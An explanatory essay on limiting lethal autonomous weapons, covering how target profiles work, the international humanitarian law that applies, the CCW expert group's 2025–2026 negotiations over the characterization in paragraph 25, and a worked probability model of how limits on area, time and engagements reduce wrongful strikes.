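# Setting limits on lethal autonomous weapons: engineering, diplomacy and public politics

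## What autonomous weapons are and what a limit on them would do

A lethal autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without intervention by a human operator. Much of this equipment looks nothing like the "killer robots" that newspapers and campaigners often describe. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts close-in guns that shoot at incoming missiles, active protection systems, certain loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area until they find something to strike) and mines as autonomous weapons. Only some of these use artificial intelligence. States have discussed since 2014 whether such weapons need their own rules.

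### One attack, step by step

Suppose a commander wants to stop enemy tanks that will use a certain road sometime during the night. Her crew prepares a loitering munition with a heat sensor and loads a target profile, which is the set of sensor conditions that makes the weapon treat something as a target. Here the profile is the heat pattern of a vehicle engine. The crew launches the munition and takes no further action. The sensor measures heat from the ground below, and software compares each reading with the profile. If a reading matches, the munition dives and explodes. Otherwise, it keeps circling.

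Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises weapons, called this chain the "sensor-analysis-force process" in a 2019 discussion paper. He contrasted it with how an ordinary gun or bomb works. An artillery crew applies force to a "where and when", because somebody has judged that the target is at that spot at that moment. The crew of the loitering munition applies force to a "what" and leaves the where and when open. As a result, the person who activates the weapon does not know exactly whom or what it will strike, or precisely where or when, as Neil Davison explains in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*.

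The profile matters a great deal because it only approximates what the commander means by a target. Moyes's simplest example is the anti-personnel mine. Its designers want it to kill enemy soldiers, but a common profile is "weight greater than 10 kg", which a farmer or a cow also meets. An anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kg has a narrower profile, since fewer things press that hard. The munition over the road has the same problem. Civilian lorries also have hot engines, so the chance of hitting a tank depends partly on how many lorries are nearby that night. The crew could load a narrower profile, but the munition would then miss real tanks whose heat pattern falls slightly outside it.

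On the same night, the pilot of a remotely piloted drone would see on a screen that the first vehicle is a lorry and hold fire. Such a drone may leave every decision about targets and force to its operator, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out. Decision-support software might sift the night's surveillance images and propose six vehicles as targets, but people would then decide whether to attack any of them. The ICRC excludes these systems from its definition of autonomous weapons, along with weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target somebody has already picked.

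Another common way to sort weapons is by the operator's place in the "loop". The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) distinguishes weapons that do nothing without a person (in the loop), weapons that do some things alone while a person can always step in (on the loop), and weapons that select and engage targets by themselves (out of the loop). The last boundary is blurry, because the value of an off switch depends on whether anyone has time to use it. The entry classes a sentry gun as out of the loop even though a commander can switch it off, because once running it picks and shoots its own targets, often too fast for a person to follow and object.

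### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. It has almost no rules specific to autonomous weapons, but its general rules apply to them as they do to rifles, and the duties fall on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks. Five of these rules matter most here.

The first is distinction, which requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A tank is a military objective by nature, whereas a civilian vehicle is one by use, and only while an army is using it for a purpose such as carrying troops. The ICRC considers this difference decisive for a weapon that identifies targets by a fixed profile. A weapon that responds to the signature of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one that targets a model of utility truck taken over by enemy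 soldiers may well strike the same model carrying fleeing families.

The rule of proportionality applies when civilians are near a lawful target. Attackers must not proceed if they expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Destroying the same tank may be lawful in an empty field but unlawful beside a crowded clinic.

The duty of precautions in attack requires people to do everything feasible to verify the target, to keep harm to civilians low, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If a commander could just as well use a weapon that lets somebody intervene before the strike, this duty may require her to choose it. In the ICRC's view, she cannot meet the duty by relying only on a built-in self-deactivation device.

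IHL also bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature because users cannot direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC's leading candidate for this category is a weapon whose learning software changes what it fires at after launch. A weapon that is not indiscriminate by nature can still be used in an indiscriminate attack, for instance if the crew sends the heat-seeking munition over a road they know civilians use.

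Finally, nobody may attack a person who is out of the fight (legally, *hors de combat*) because he is surrendering or because wounds or sickness have left him defenceless. In sensor readings, a soldier laying down his rifle and raising his hands can resemble one about to raise his rifle and fire.

### What a limit would do

All these judgements depend on circumstances, and with an autonomous weapon people have to make them in advance. Lawyers disagree about when an "attack" by such a weapon begins. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation, since no person assesses anything after that. On this reading, whoever activates the weapon must make these judgements for every strike that might follow, whatever triggers it and wherever and whenever it happens while the weapon is active. Nobody could do that for a munition that could roam a province for a week.

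A defined scope is a set of limits that people place in advance on a weapon's types of target, area, duration and number of engagements. Suppose the crew narrows the target profile to one model of tank, confines the munition to a stretch of road that civilians have left, and allows it twenty minutes and a single strike. The commander still does not know which tank it will hit, but she has far fewer possible outcomes to consider because each limit removes some of them. Twenty minutes leaves little time for a bus of evacuees to arrive, and the single-strike limit means that an error in the profile can cause at most one wrong strike.

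Armed forces already observe some limits on autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, they generally use them only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with an operator who watches and can intervene. Mines are the main exception, and the harm they did led states to write special treaties. A legal limit would therefore largely make current practice mandatory. The ICRC worries that this practice is eroding as armed forces invest in swarms, weapons for offensive use and weapons that can attack a wider range of targets.

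### Where states negotiate, and who presses them

The main forum for discussing limits on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts particular weapons that cause needless suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has a general framework and, so far, five protocols, one of which bans blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include all the major military powers. They decide by consensus, so in practice one determined objector can block a decision.

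People judge that rule very differently. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing to diplomats, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch preferred a slow agreement "with everybody on board" to a quick one with little support among militarily significant states. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, blames years of stalemate on states that use the rule to block progress.

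In den Bosch chaired the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on these weapons, which has been at work since 2017. Every party to the CCW may take part, and other states, humanitarian organisations and academics attend as observers. Since 2023 the Group's task had been to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant writing down what rules might contain while leaving open whether they would be binding. It adopted such a set by consensus on 4 September 2026. In November the CCW's review conference gave the Group two more years to develop an instrument but, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

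Two of the observers, the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots, come up constantly. The ICRC has a mandate to prevent suffering in armed conflict by promoting and strengthening IHL, so governments treat its legal opinions with particular respect. It has asked for new binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems* claims that in recent decades states have adopted no treaty against a weapon without the ICRC's active involvement. Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of civil society groups that wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. The ICRC's proposals have nearly the same structure.

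### The claim in four premises

Many engineers, lawyers and diplomats believe that the technical side of all this is manageable and that politics is the hard part. Their claim rests on four premises:

1. People can bound the scope of an autonomous weapon by target, area, duration and number of engagements.
2. Users can test those bounds, and other states can check them.
3. A weapon that stays within such bounds can satisfy both law and ethics.
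4. What is missing is agreement among states, and pressure from publics to produce it.

The first premise has the widest support. Moyes bases his proposal on it and asks for legal duties to control the time, duration and location of any use. A June 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, summarised in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, included restrictions on the type of target among the controls a weapon needs. The draft that in den Bosch presented in 2025 contained all these kinds of limits, along with self-destruct mechanisms and a provision that a weapon must not be able to change its own mission parameters without human judgement and control.

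Campaigners address the fourth premise. Human Rights Watch and its partners say that states have already identified the elements of a treaty and need only decide to negotiate one. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counts more than 70 states that had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the Group's text by August 2026. Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* quotes a joint statement by a group of states that called the draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations". Of the more than 70 states, 66 were parties to the CCW, which is just over half of its parties and far short of what a consensus rule requires.

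Russia disputes this premise. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that existing law applies in full, that he saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. If he is right, the law has no gap to fill. Austria's delegate wanted a protocol because he feared that national interpretations would differ. *Warfare* raises another doubt about the premise, which would apply even if every government wanted a treaty. It is hard to write lasting rules for a technology that may look very different in five years.

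Doubts about the second premise come largely from people who want limits. The ICRC argues that nobody can predict how a complex swarm will behave except as a set of probabilities, and finds it hard to accept that a commander could foresee the effects well enough to control them. Moyes argues that when a machine has learned a target profile from data, the things that falsely match it may look nothing like the target to a human, so testers may not know what to test for. He also thinks national weapon reviews, in which each state examines its own weapons, are not a sufficient check.

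*Warfare* reports a continuing dispute over whether machines can meet the demands of international humanitarian law at all, which counts against the third premise. The ICRC objects more specifically that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. Moyes adds the moral objection that such a weapon kills people because they produce certain sensor readings, which remains true even if the weapon operates for a shorter time or over a smaller area.

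The ICRC and Article 36 appear on both sides because they would prohibit the weapons for which the second or third premise fails and regulate the rest. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. It leaves a narrower claim than the one above, limited to weapons that people understand well and aim only at objects. Even for these, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military objectives by nature, in places without civilians. How much of the world's arsenal this claim covers depends on how broadly states define "autonomous".

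## Deciding which weapons the rules cover

Since 1980 the United States Navy has defended its ships with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles. More than twenty other states have adopted it. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how Phalanx searches, tracks, fires and checks whether it has hit, all without operator input along the way. If an autonomous weapon is one that selects and engages targets by itself, navies have had them for over forty years, and a rule covering them would apply to equipment that many governments rely on. A definition limited to machines that understand what their commander wants and work out how to achieve it would cover no existing weapon. Because the definition determines which weapons a rule covers, diplomats spent years working on that paragraph, even though it forbids nothing by itself.

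### Broad and demanding definitions

The United States Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, an internal policy, defines autonomous weapon systems broadly, as those that can choose and attack targets after activation "without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts if an operator is watching and could override it. The ICRC defines the term in nearly the same words. Both definitions depend on what a weapon does, not the technology inside it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that they therefore cover purely mechanical devices as well as the most sophisticated AI. *What are LAWS?*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines among the most common weapons with autonomous functions.

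The Pentagon can accept such a broad definition because its directive regulates autonomous weapons without banning them, so ships can keep Phalanx even though it counts as autonomous. The directive also has a separate category of semi-autonomous weapons, each "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This category includes missiles that home on a selected target, so the United States keeps them outside any rule written for autonomous weapons. The ICRC has no weapons of its own to protect, and a broad definition lets its proposals cover more weapons. The ICRC (2026) is concerned about users who cannot know what they will strike, which applies to people who use mines as well as those who use drones with learning software.

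The British Ministry of Defence chose a narrower definition. Its 2017 doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and declared that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Missile-defence guns and homing munitions don't understand intent, so Britain could own, buy or build them without contradicting the declaration. Lundgren and Wood think the ministry chose this definition so that it could publicly reject autonomous weapons without restricting itself. In 2022 it replaced the doctrine with a looser definition, which is still narrower than the American one.

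In a 2022 working paper for the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, China listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: a lethal payload, no human intervention or control from start to finish, no way to stop it once it has started, killing regardless of conditions and targets, and learning that expands its abilities beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable, an off switch is enough to make it acceptable. On that reading, China can support a ban on unacceptable weapons and still keep almost any weapon an army would want to use.

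A ban based on a demanding definition would also add very little to existing law. A weapon that rewrote its own programming in the field could not pass the tests and legal reviews that states must already carry out, so Lundgren and Wood conclude that deploying it would be illegal even without a new ban. They aim this argument at a definition by two scholars, Taddeo and Blanchard, which is a little unfair because that definition says only that an autonomous weapon "may also be endowed" with an ability to change its own rules. The argument works better against the Chinese list, because existing law already forbids the use of a weapon that kills regardless of target.

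### From the December draft to paragraph 25

The Group's own drafts also defined autonomous weapons by what they do, and delegations disagreed about particular words. Chair in den Bosch's September 2025 draft used two verbs, "select" and "engage", for what an autonomous weapon does without a human user intervening. A few delegations wanted to restore a third verb, "identify", from earlier drafts. Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, reports that states meant different things by "identify".

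"Identifying a target" can mean two things. A munition that circles over a road looking for engine heat identifies a target in the first sense when it recognises a matching heat pattern below. In the second sense, the crew identified the target before launch, when they drew up that pattern. If the second meaning prevailed, a weapon would have to write its own target profile to count as autonomous. The definition would then exclude this munition and many other weapons that diplomats had been discussing for ten years.

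The next draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), is dated 18 December 2025. It restored "identify", and its sub-paragraph A rules out the narrow reading by providing that a system still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon when a human operator sets the target's parameters.

The word "lethal" had divided the Group for longer. It appears in the Group's mandate, and states including China, Russia and the United States insisted on it. Brazil, Switzerland and many others answered that IHL does not classify weapons by whether they kill, and that death is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of it. The December draft kept "lethal" in the name of the weapons it described, but its sub-paragraph B removed most of the word's effect by providing that a weapon is not excluded just because it can be used without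 killing anyone. Sub-paragraph C left the description open to later changes, including the exclusion of certain types of system.

When the Group met for its last session on 31 August 2026, the draft of sub-paragraph A had a second sentence. The older sentence kept a weapon within the description even if people had determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. The new one excluded weapons that people send against a specific target or group of targets they have chosen. In the transcript of the debate, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the German delegate calls this the exclusion of "fire-and-forget" systems, which are missiles that need no guidance after launch. The exclusion closely resembles the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category.

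Delegations then disagreed about where to put the word "specific". In den Bosch, the chair, proposed "specific group of targets", while the ICRC, Bangladesh, Panama and others preferred "group of specific targets". Bangladesh's delegate said that under the chair's wording, people might name a broad category and leave the machine to pick out individual targets within it, whereas the alternative would mean that a person had determined each target in the group. South Korea's delegate sided with the chair and suggested that a common understanding of the phrase would be enough, and the text kept the chair's word order.

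South Korea also wanted the main sentence to mention lethality, through the words "with lethal force". Ireland feared that this would upset the compromise in sub-paragraph B. New Zealand was cautious and thought any such addition would need an express understanding that "lethal" refers to what the weapon can do, since a particular use may kill nobody. The adopted wording comes close to meeting that condition. Under paragraph 25, a system must be "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging without an operator stepping in, and of doing all three "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood quote these words from the Group's final report, which UNODA lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

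Much else was dropped from the report in the last days. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the result "significantly watered down", but counts the characterization of autonomous weapons among its positive elements. The Group's own term, "characterization", indicates that states have agreed on a working description and could still negotiate a legal definition.

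### What the chair put on record

On the last evening, before the Group adopted its report, in den Bosch opened a formal session to record how the Group understood paragraph 25. The United Nations transcript of that session is not an official record and was generated by speech-recognition software, so its exact wording may contain errors, but Lundgren and Wood's quotation from the report confirms the key phrase, "capable of".

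According to the transcript, in den Bosch said that this phrase governs everything after it, including the manner of engagement. So the test for any weapon is whether it could identify, select and engage a target by itself and kill somebody in the process. Its intended purpose and primary function are irrelevant. He added that the Group had considered proposals framed in those terms and had not adopted them. Ireland had objected that one of them, which would have inserted a reference to design, would create another loophole. A manufacturer could describe a drone as an anti-vehicle weapon without mentioning that it could kill the driver.

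He then explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people determine only a category or class, and the system selects which objects within it to attack, the exclusion does not apply and the weapon remains covered. This explanation addressed much of Bangladesh's concern without moving the adjective.

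It also put the boundary about where Sari thinks it belongs. He argues that neither identification nor selection is ever wholly the machine's work, since a person has at least chosen the category of target. A definition therefore cannot rest on those terms alone and has to consider how the operator and the system divide the work. This division has legal consequences, because an operator who has picked out one tank can verify before launch that it is a military objective, while an operator who has picked only the category "tanks" has no particular tank to verify yet.

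Nobody in the session disputed these understandings. Only Türkiye replied, calling the characterization descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings, as sub-paragraph C allows. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" Sub-paragraph C gives some reason to doubt the agreement, because it leaves governments free to seek a narrower text later. But a government that claimed it had always read paragraph 25 as a test of purpose would have to explain why it did not say so that evening.

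### Five weapons put through the text

An anti-personnel landmine falls inside paragraph 25, although the fit is awkward. It combines an explosive charge with a fuse, it can kill, and nobody operates it when it goes off. The people who laid it specified only a characteristic of potential targets, their weight, so the inclusion in sub-paragraph A applies. The verb "select" fits less well. Sari notes that in everyday usage selecting means choosing between alternatives by some criterion. A fuse that fires under a man but not under a fox does apply a criterion, but it never compares two candidates. States that dislike this result could exclude mines under the room that sub-paragraph C leaves for later changes, and they would have a decent argument, since mines already have their own CCW protocol.

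The capability test also covers Phalanx. The gun normally shoots at missiles, which carry no crew, so it would usually kill nobody, but it can also fire at aircraft with people in them. A sailor ready to switch it off does not exempt it, because the gun can still run through the whole sequence without him.

The Israeli Harpy is a radar-seeking loitering munition, which dives on the source of a radar signal. Its crew chooses the class of signal and the munition selects the particular radar, so paragraph 25 covers it. The chair's first understanding matters a lot in this case. Harpy's purpose is to destroy equipment, so its owner could argue that it is not a lethal weapon under a test of purpose, but it is one under a test of capability because striking a radar can kill the radar's crew.

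Suppose a pilot marks a tank on her screen, and the drone then homes in on it by itself, even if the radio link fails. The paragraph doesn't cover this drone because a person has determined the specific target. The drone may use far more computing than a mine or Harpy does, but the amount of computing is not part of the test.

Ireland's delegate thought that this exclusion could leave troublesome weapons outside the rules. The operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. This matters little for a drone that strikes ten seconds after the pilot marks a tank, but it is serious for one that follows a lorry for hours while soldiers get out and a family gets in. Brazil had proposed an addition tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack, and Ireland, New Zealand and Panama supported it. The understandings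 that in den Bosch recorded do not mention time.

The rules would cover a drone ordered to attack any tank in a valley. The orders limit it to one type of target and one area, but the drone still chooses which tanks to strike. The rules would regulate limits of this kind, and setting them does not exempt a weapon.

The result reverses if scouts find a column of six tanks at a ford and the commander orders the drone to attack that column. She has identified a particular formation, as in den Bosch's own example of a specific group, so the exclusion applies even though the drone selects which of the six to hit. If a recovery vehicle with civilian mechanics joins the column after launch, the drone may classify it as part of the group. The wording "group of specific targets" would have made it clearer that the commander had chosen only those six tanks.

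The drone that homes on a marked tank and the one that hunts through the valley could be the same aircraft in two modes. The chair's capability test suggests that paragraph 25 always covers such an aircraft, since it is capable of hunting even on a day when the pilot marks every target. The exclusion, however, depends on what people determined for a particular attack, which suggests that the aircraft's coverage can change from one mission to the next. In den Bosch asked delegations to read the two sentences of sub-paragraph A "together and consistently", but he did not address a weapon with both modes. A future treaty will need to, because the modes may differ only by a software setting.

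### Whether the text is too broad

Lundgren and Wood think paragraph 25 covers far too much. They argue that many systems engage only equipment but can still kill people, for instance when debris from a target falls on an inhabited area. Under paragraph 25, an interceptor that nobody has ever aimed at a person therefore counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. In their view, lethality depends at least as much on how an object is used as on the object itself, since someone can kill with a household hammer or use high explosive without killing anyone. If a definition has to include the word "lethal", they would reserve it for weapons designed to be lethal. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers is a precedent, because it depends on what the laser was designed to do.

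They also find a gap in definitions based on what a weapon "can" do. A malfunctioning weapon may, strictly speaking, be unable to select and engage targets, so the rules would not cover it just when it should cause concern. They propose adding the words "if properly functioning".

More broadly, Lundgren and Wood propose that people stop looking for a single definition. Their base definition covers any machine-based weapon system that, when working properly, can identify, select and engage targets after activation without human input at the time. The term "machine-based" excludes combat dogs, which would otherwise fit the usual wording. Whoever writes a rule then adds the terms that rule needs. A rule about attacks on people would specify anti-personnel weapons, which would exclude missile-defence guns. Lundgren and Wood think this distinction makes sense because a weapon that targets vehicles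 or missiles can often rely on very distinct markers, and raises fewer moral and legal problems than one that has to recognise a combatant. Similarly, a rule about weapons that learn in the field would name that ability. They want the people concerned to agree on each definition together and to be open about their political aims for it.

Supporters of a broad text reply that a weapon can fall under the characterization without being prohibited, because the prohibitions are in a different part of the text. Several delegations made this point in the September 2025 session that Varella describes. The prohibitions in the December draft applied to weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with IHL, and to uses whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Other covered weapons were subject to duties such as legal review, realistic testing,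 training, and a means of timely deactivation or self-destruction. A navy with Phalanx would mostly have to continue what it already does, while an army with old mines that stay live until something treads on them would have more trouble complying.

On this view, the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Lundgren and Wood's base definition is about as broad as paragraph 25, and they accept that breadth is useful for establishing fundamental norms, which make up most of the set of elements. The distinctions they want to add to the definition can go into the individual rules instead. Their argument about "lethal" is stronger. If a weapon only has to be capable of killing, nearly every weapon that uses physical force qualifies, and the word remains mainly because some states would not agree to a text without it.

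A description that is too narrow does more damage than one that is too broad. If paragraph 25 covers a weapon that needs no special rules, negotiators can exempt it or give it light duties. If the paragraph leaves a weapon out, only the general law applies to it, however long it flies after its pilot has marked a target. A broad description still carries risks for governments. Duties take money and time, and later negotiators could attach a prohibition to a description that a government accepts today. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations.

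The breadth of paragraph 25 also makes the engineers' claim harder to defend. Their claim that people can confine autonomous weapons to a defined scope now has to hold for a mine that may lie in a field for years, as well as for a gun that a crew switches on when missiles approach.

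## Limiting a weapon by target, place, time and number of attacks

A mine in a field and a ship's missile-defence gun both fire in response to a sensor reading, and they differ mostly in how people limit their use. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) survey military uses of artificial intelligence in *Stop Saying "AI"* and warn that a system alone rarely shows whether its use is permissible. The context and the limits on its use usually matter far more. The engineers' case rests on the same idea. If that idea is right, governments can accept an imperfect weapon as long as people limit its use well.

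The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 asked for limits on target types, area, duration and number of engagements, a means of stopping the weapon in time, and a bar on significant changes to its mission parameters without human involvement. Limiting target types makes a wrong strike less likely in any one encounter, while limiting area and duration reduces the number of encounters. A cap on engagements limits the damage when the weapon errs. The ability to stop the weapon and the bar on changes keep the other limits in force after launch.

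### Target types and the profile that stands in for them

People limit the types of target by choosing what goes into the target profile, which can contain only what the weapon's sensor measures. Certain torpedoes respond to sounds, certain missile-defence systems to radar signals, and some anti-armour munitions to a combination of heat and shape. These characteristics are proxies that usually accompany what the users want to hit, not legal categories. People decide from evidence and law whether something is a "combatant" or a "military objective".

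Richard Moyes's paper for Article 36 distinguishes between the things people intend to attack and the things that match a weapon's target profile. The two sets overlap, but something can match the profile without being an intended target, and a weapon that attacks it has not malfunctioned.

The overlap between the two sets varies a lot. A profile built from the acoustic signature of one enemy ship will match little else. The 150 kg threshold of a common anti-vehicle mine is less selective. Whoever chose it was presumably thinking of people who stand or walk. No child weighs that much, but sports scientists at Loughborough University, working for the charity Landmine Action in 2001, found that a skipping child can easily press down harder than that.

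Moyes thinks a commander needs to know which things will match a weapon's profile, including those she does not want to hit, but does not expect her to know the sensor values in it. If testers tried a heat profile only on armoured vehicles and then told her that it "targets armoured vehicles", she would misunderstand what the weapon does. If she understands it correctly, she can make up for a crude profile by choosing where to use the weapon. Moyes quotes a legal commentary on anti-armour munitions, which says that an attack with them is more likely to be lawful in a desert full of military vehicles than in a populated area where military and civilian vehicles mix.

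Some participants in the debate have suggested adding a second profile, of things to spare. The weapon would attack a vehicle's heat shape unless its sensors also detected something like a medical emblem. Moyes thinks this is mostly a bad idea. Ambulances come in many forms, and their markings are not always visible. The law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, but this weapon would spare only those with a sign it can recognise. Two interacting profiles are also harder to predict than one, and the safeguard might lead commanders to attack in places they would otherwise have avoided. He objects less to a ship's missile-defence gun that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because few things fly there and they are easy to identify. Even so, he suggests that people should judge the expected harm to civilians as if no such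 safeguard existed.

### Area and duration

A crew limits the area by setting a boundary, and the duration by setting a time when the search ends. The relevant area and duration are where and for how long a sensor reading can trigger force, which may be much less than the weapon's range or flying time. For example, a munition can fly a long way to a valley with its search function off and look for targets only there.

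Tighter limits put fewer civilians within reach of the weapon. They also let the commander know more about the place, since she can have two square kilometres watched far more closely than two hundred. Her information also goes out of date. In 2019 the ICRC told the Group that combatants must make their legal assessments reasonably close in time to the strike, and that any planning assumptions must stay valid until then. The starting time therefore matters as much as the duration. Even a twenty-minute search relies on old information if it begins twelve hours after the last reconnaissance.

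These limits can fail if the people inside the boundary change, for example when residents flee a nearby town. A weapon may also stray across the boundary if jamming disrupts its satellite navigation. Armies can weaken the limits, too, by defining "attack" broadly. IHL requires a legal judgement for each attack, and Moyes worries that armed forces will treat a long search over a wide area, with many strikes on unrelated objects, as a single attack that needs only one judgement.

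How long an advance judgement remains valid is an open question, according to a 2021 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that Sari cites. He argues that a person activating a weapon cannot fully meet the duty to verify its target if the weapon has yet to find it. If he is right, a tight boundary and a short search narrow the gap between judgement and strike but cannot close it.

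People can also control what is inside the boundary. For certain landmines, one CCW rule requires a marked and fenced perimeter, monitored by soldiers, to keep civilians out. These measures fail when the fence falls down or the soldiers have to flee. Moyes also objects that they shift the burden onto civilians, who have to keep away from places where they may live or work.

### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers and a deliberately simple model. A munition searches for tanks in an area that civilian lorries also use. Some lorries look enough like tanks to its sensor to risk a match. The expected number of wrongful engagements is

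E = r × A × T × p

where r is the number of civilian lookalikes that enter each square kilometre per hour, A is the area in square kilometres, T is the duration in hours, and p is the share of lookalikes that the weapon misidentifies as tanks. If errors happen independently of one another, the chance of no wrongful engagement is e^(−E), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one is therefore 1 − e^(−E). In all three cases below, r is 3.

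| Case | A (km²) | T (hours) | p | E | Chance of at least one wrongful engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide scope | 20 | 2 | 0.01 | 1.2 | about 70% |
| Narrow scope | 2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | about 3% |
| Narrow scope, worse sensor | 2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.3 | about 26% |

In the wide case, 120 lookalikes enter the area during the search, and the weapon wrongly attacks 1.2 of them on average. In the narrow case only three enter, and the average falls to 0.03. The crew makes this fortyfold reduction with the same sensor and software, by drawing a smaller boundary and ending the search sooner. This is a strong argument for the engineers' position, because a commander can set the area A and the search time T herself but has to rely on somebody else's tests for p.

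In the third case, the sensor is ten times worse, but using it in a narrow scope still does less expected harm than using the better sensor in a wide one. However, a 26% chance of attacking a civilian lorry is high, and if the testers had reported 1% when the true figure was 10%, the commander would face that risk without knowing it.

She has even less control over r. Suppose fighting in the next valley sends families down the road and r rises from 3 to 100. In the narrow scope with the better sensor, E rises to 1 and the chance of at least one wrongful engagement is about 63%, even though the weapon and its limits have not changed. The formula also leaves out lorries already parked in the area when the search begins.

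Also, p has to be the error rate per lorry, not per look, because a circling munition may examine the same lorry many times. If each look has a 1% chance of error and the looks are independent, the chance of a wrong match after ten looks is almost 10%.

E also counts strikes, not deaths. A lorry with one driver counts the same as a bus with forty passengers, and people standing nearby are not counted. Moyes therefore wants commanders to understand both the number and size of strikes, since a warhead that throws fragments over a wide area endangers far more bystanders than a single projectile does. No value of E makes an attack lawful, so the commander still has to weigh the harm she expects against the military advantage.

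### What a cap on engagements adds

In the wide case, a weapon with plenty of ammunition has about a 34% chance of making two or more wrongful attacks. A cap of one engagement reduces that chance to zero, but it cannot prevent the first error. If no tanks come and only lorries pass, the chance of a wrongful attack is still 70%.

Limiting the number of attacks helps more when real targets are present. Suppose that four tanks also enter the area at random times and that the weapon recognises each with a probability of 90%. It then makes an average of 3.6 correct matches and 1.2 wrong ones, so one match in four is wrong. A weapon with a single shot will most likely fire it at a tank, and the chance that it hits a civilian lorry falls from 70% without tanks to about 25%. This chance rises if more lorries use the road.

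The strongest reason for a cap is that real errors are often not independent. Suppose p is still 1% on average, but the errors all fall on the same nights. The weapon never mistakes a lorry for a tank on ninety-nine nights out of a hundred, but on the hundredth, unusual weather makes every lorry match. The wide case still averages 1.2 wrongful engagements per mission, but they now come from one mission in a hundred, with 120 of them. The chance of at least one error on a given night falls from 70% to about 1%, but on the night the errors occur, a weapon without a cap attacks lorries until it runs out of ammunition.

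A narrow scope gives less protection on such a night than the table suggests. With p close to 1, the three lorries expected in the small area give E = 3, and the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 95%. The 3% in the commander's planning documents was an average over nights unlike this one. Profiles that a machine has learned from data make this problem worse, because a whole class of civilian vehicles may share the feature that causes the false match.

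A cap still works in these conditions because it doesn't depend on estimates of r or p, but it has to apply to the whole operation. If an army launches twenty munitions with the same software and allows each of them one strike, all twenty can make the same mistake. The December text listed the number of engagements as part of "the scale of the operation", which supports counting the munitions together, although a government could read the text as limiting each munition separately.

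Moyes admits that any fixed maximum number of attacks would probably be arbitrary because weapons differ so much. He would rather require commanders to set the number low enough that they can meet their legal obligations.

### Stopping the weapon and keeping its settings fixed

An off switch lets a person respond to events that nobody foresaw. An observer can end a search early after seeing families on the road, or prevent a second wrong strike after seeing the first. This requires a working radio link, somebody watching, and enough time between the warning and the strike. A weapon that neutralises itself after a set period needs none of these, but it cannot react to a bus that arrives in the fifth minute of a twenty-minute search. If the self-neutralising mechanism fails, a live explosive remains on the ground.

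Each method makes up for the other's weaknesses, so a cautious rule would require both. The December text joined them with "and/or", which allowed an army to rely on just one. That concession matters most for weapons that operate far from their crews or under jamming, because their users have good reason to leave out the off switch.

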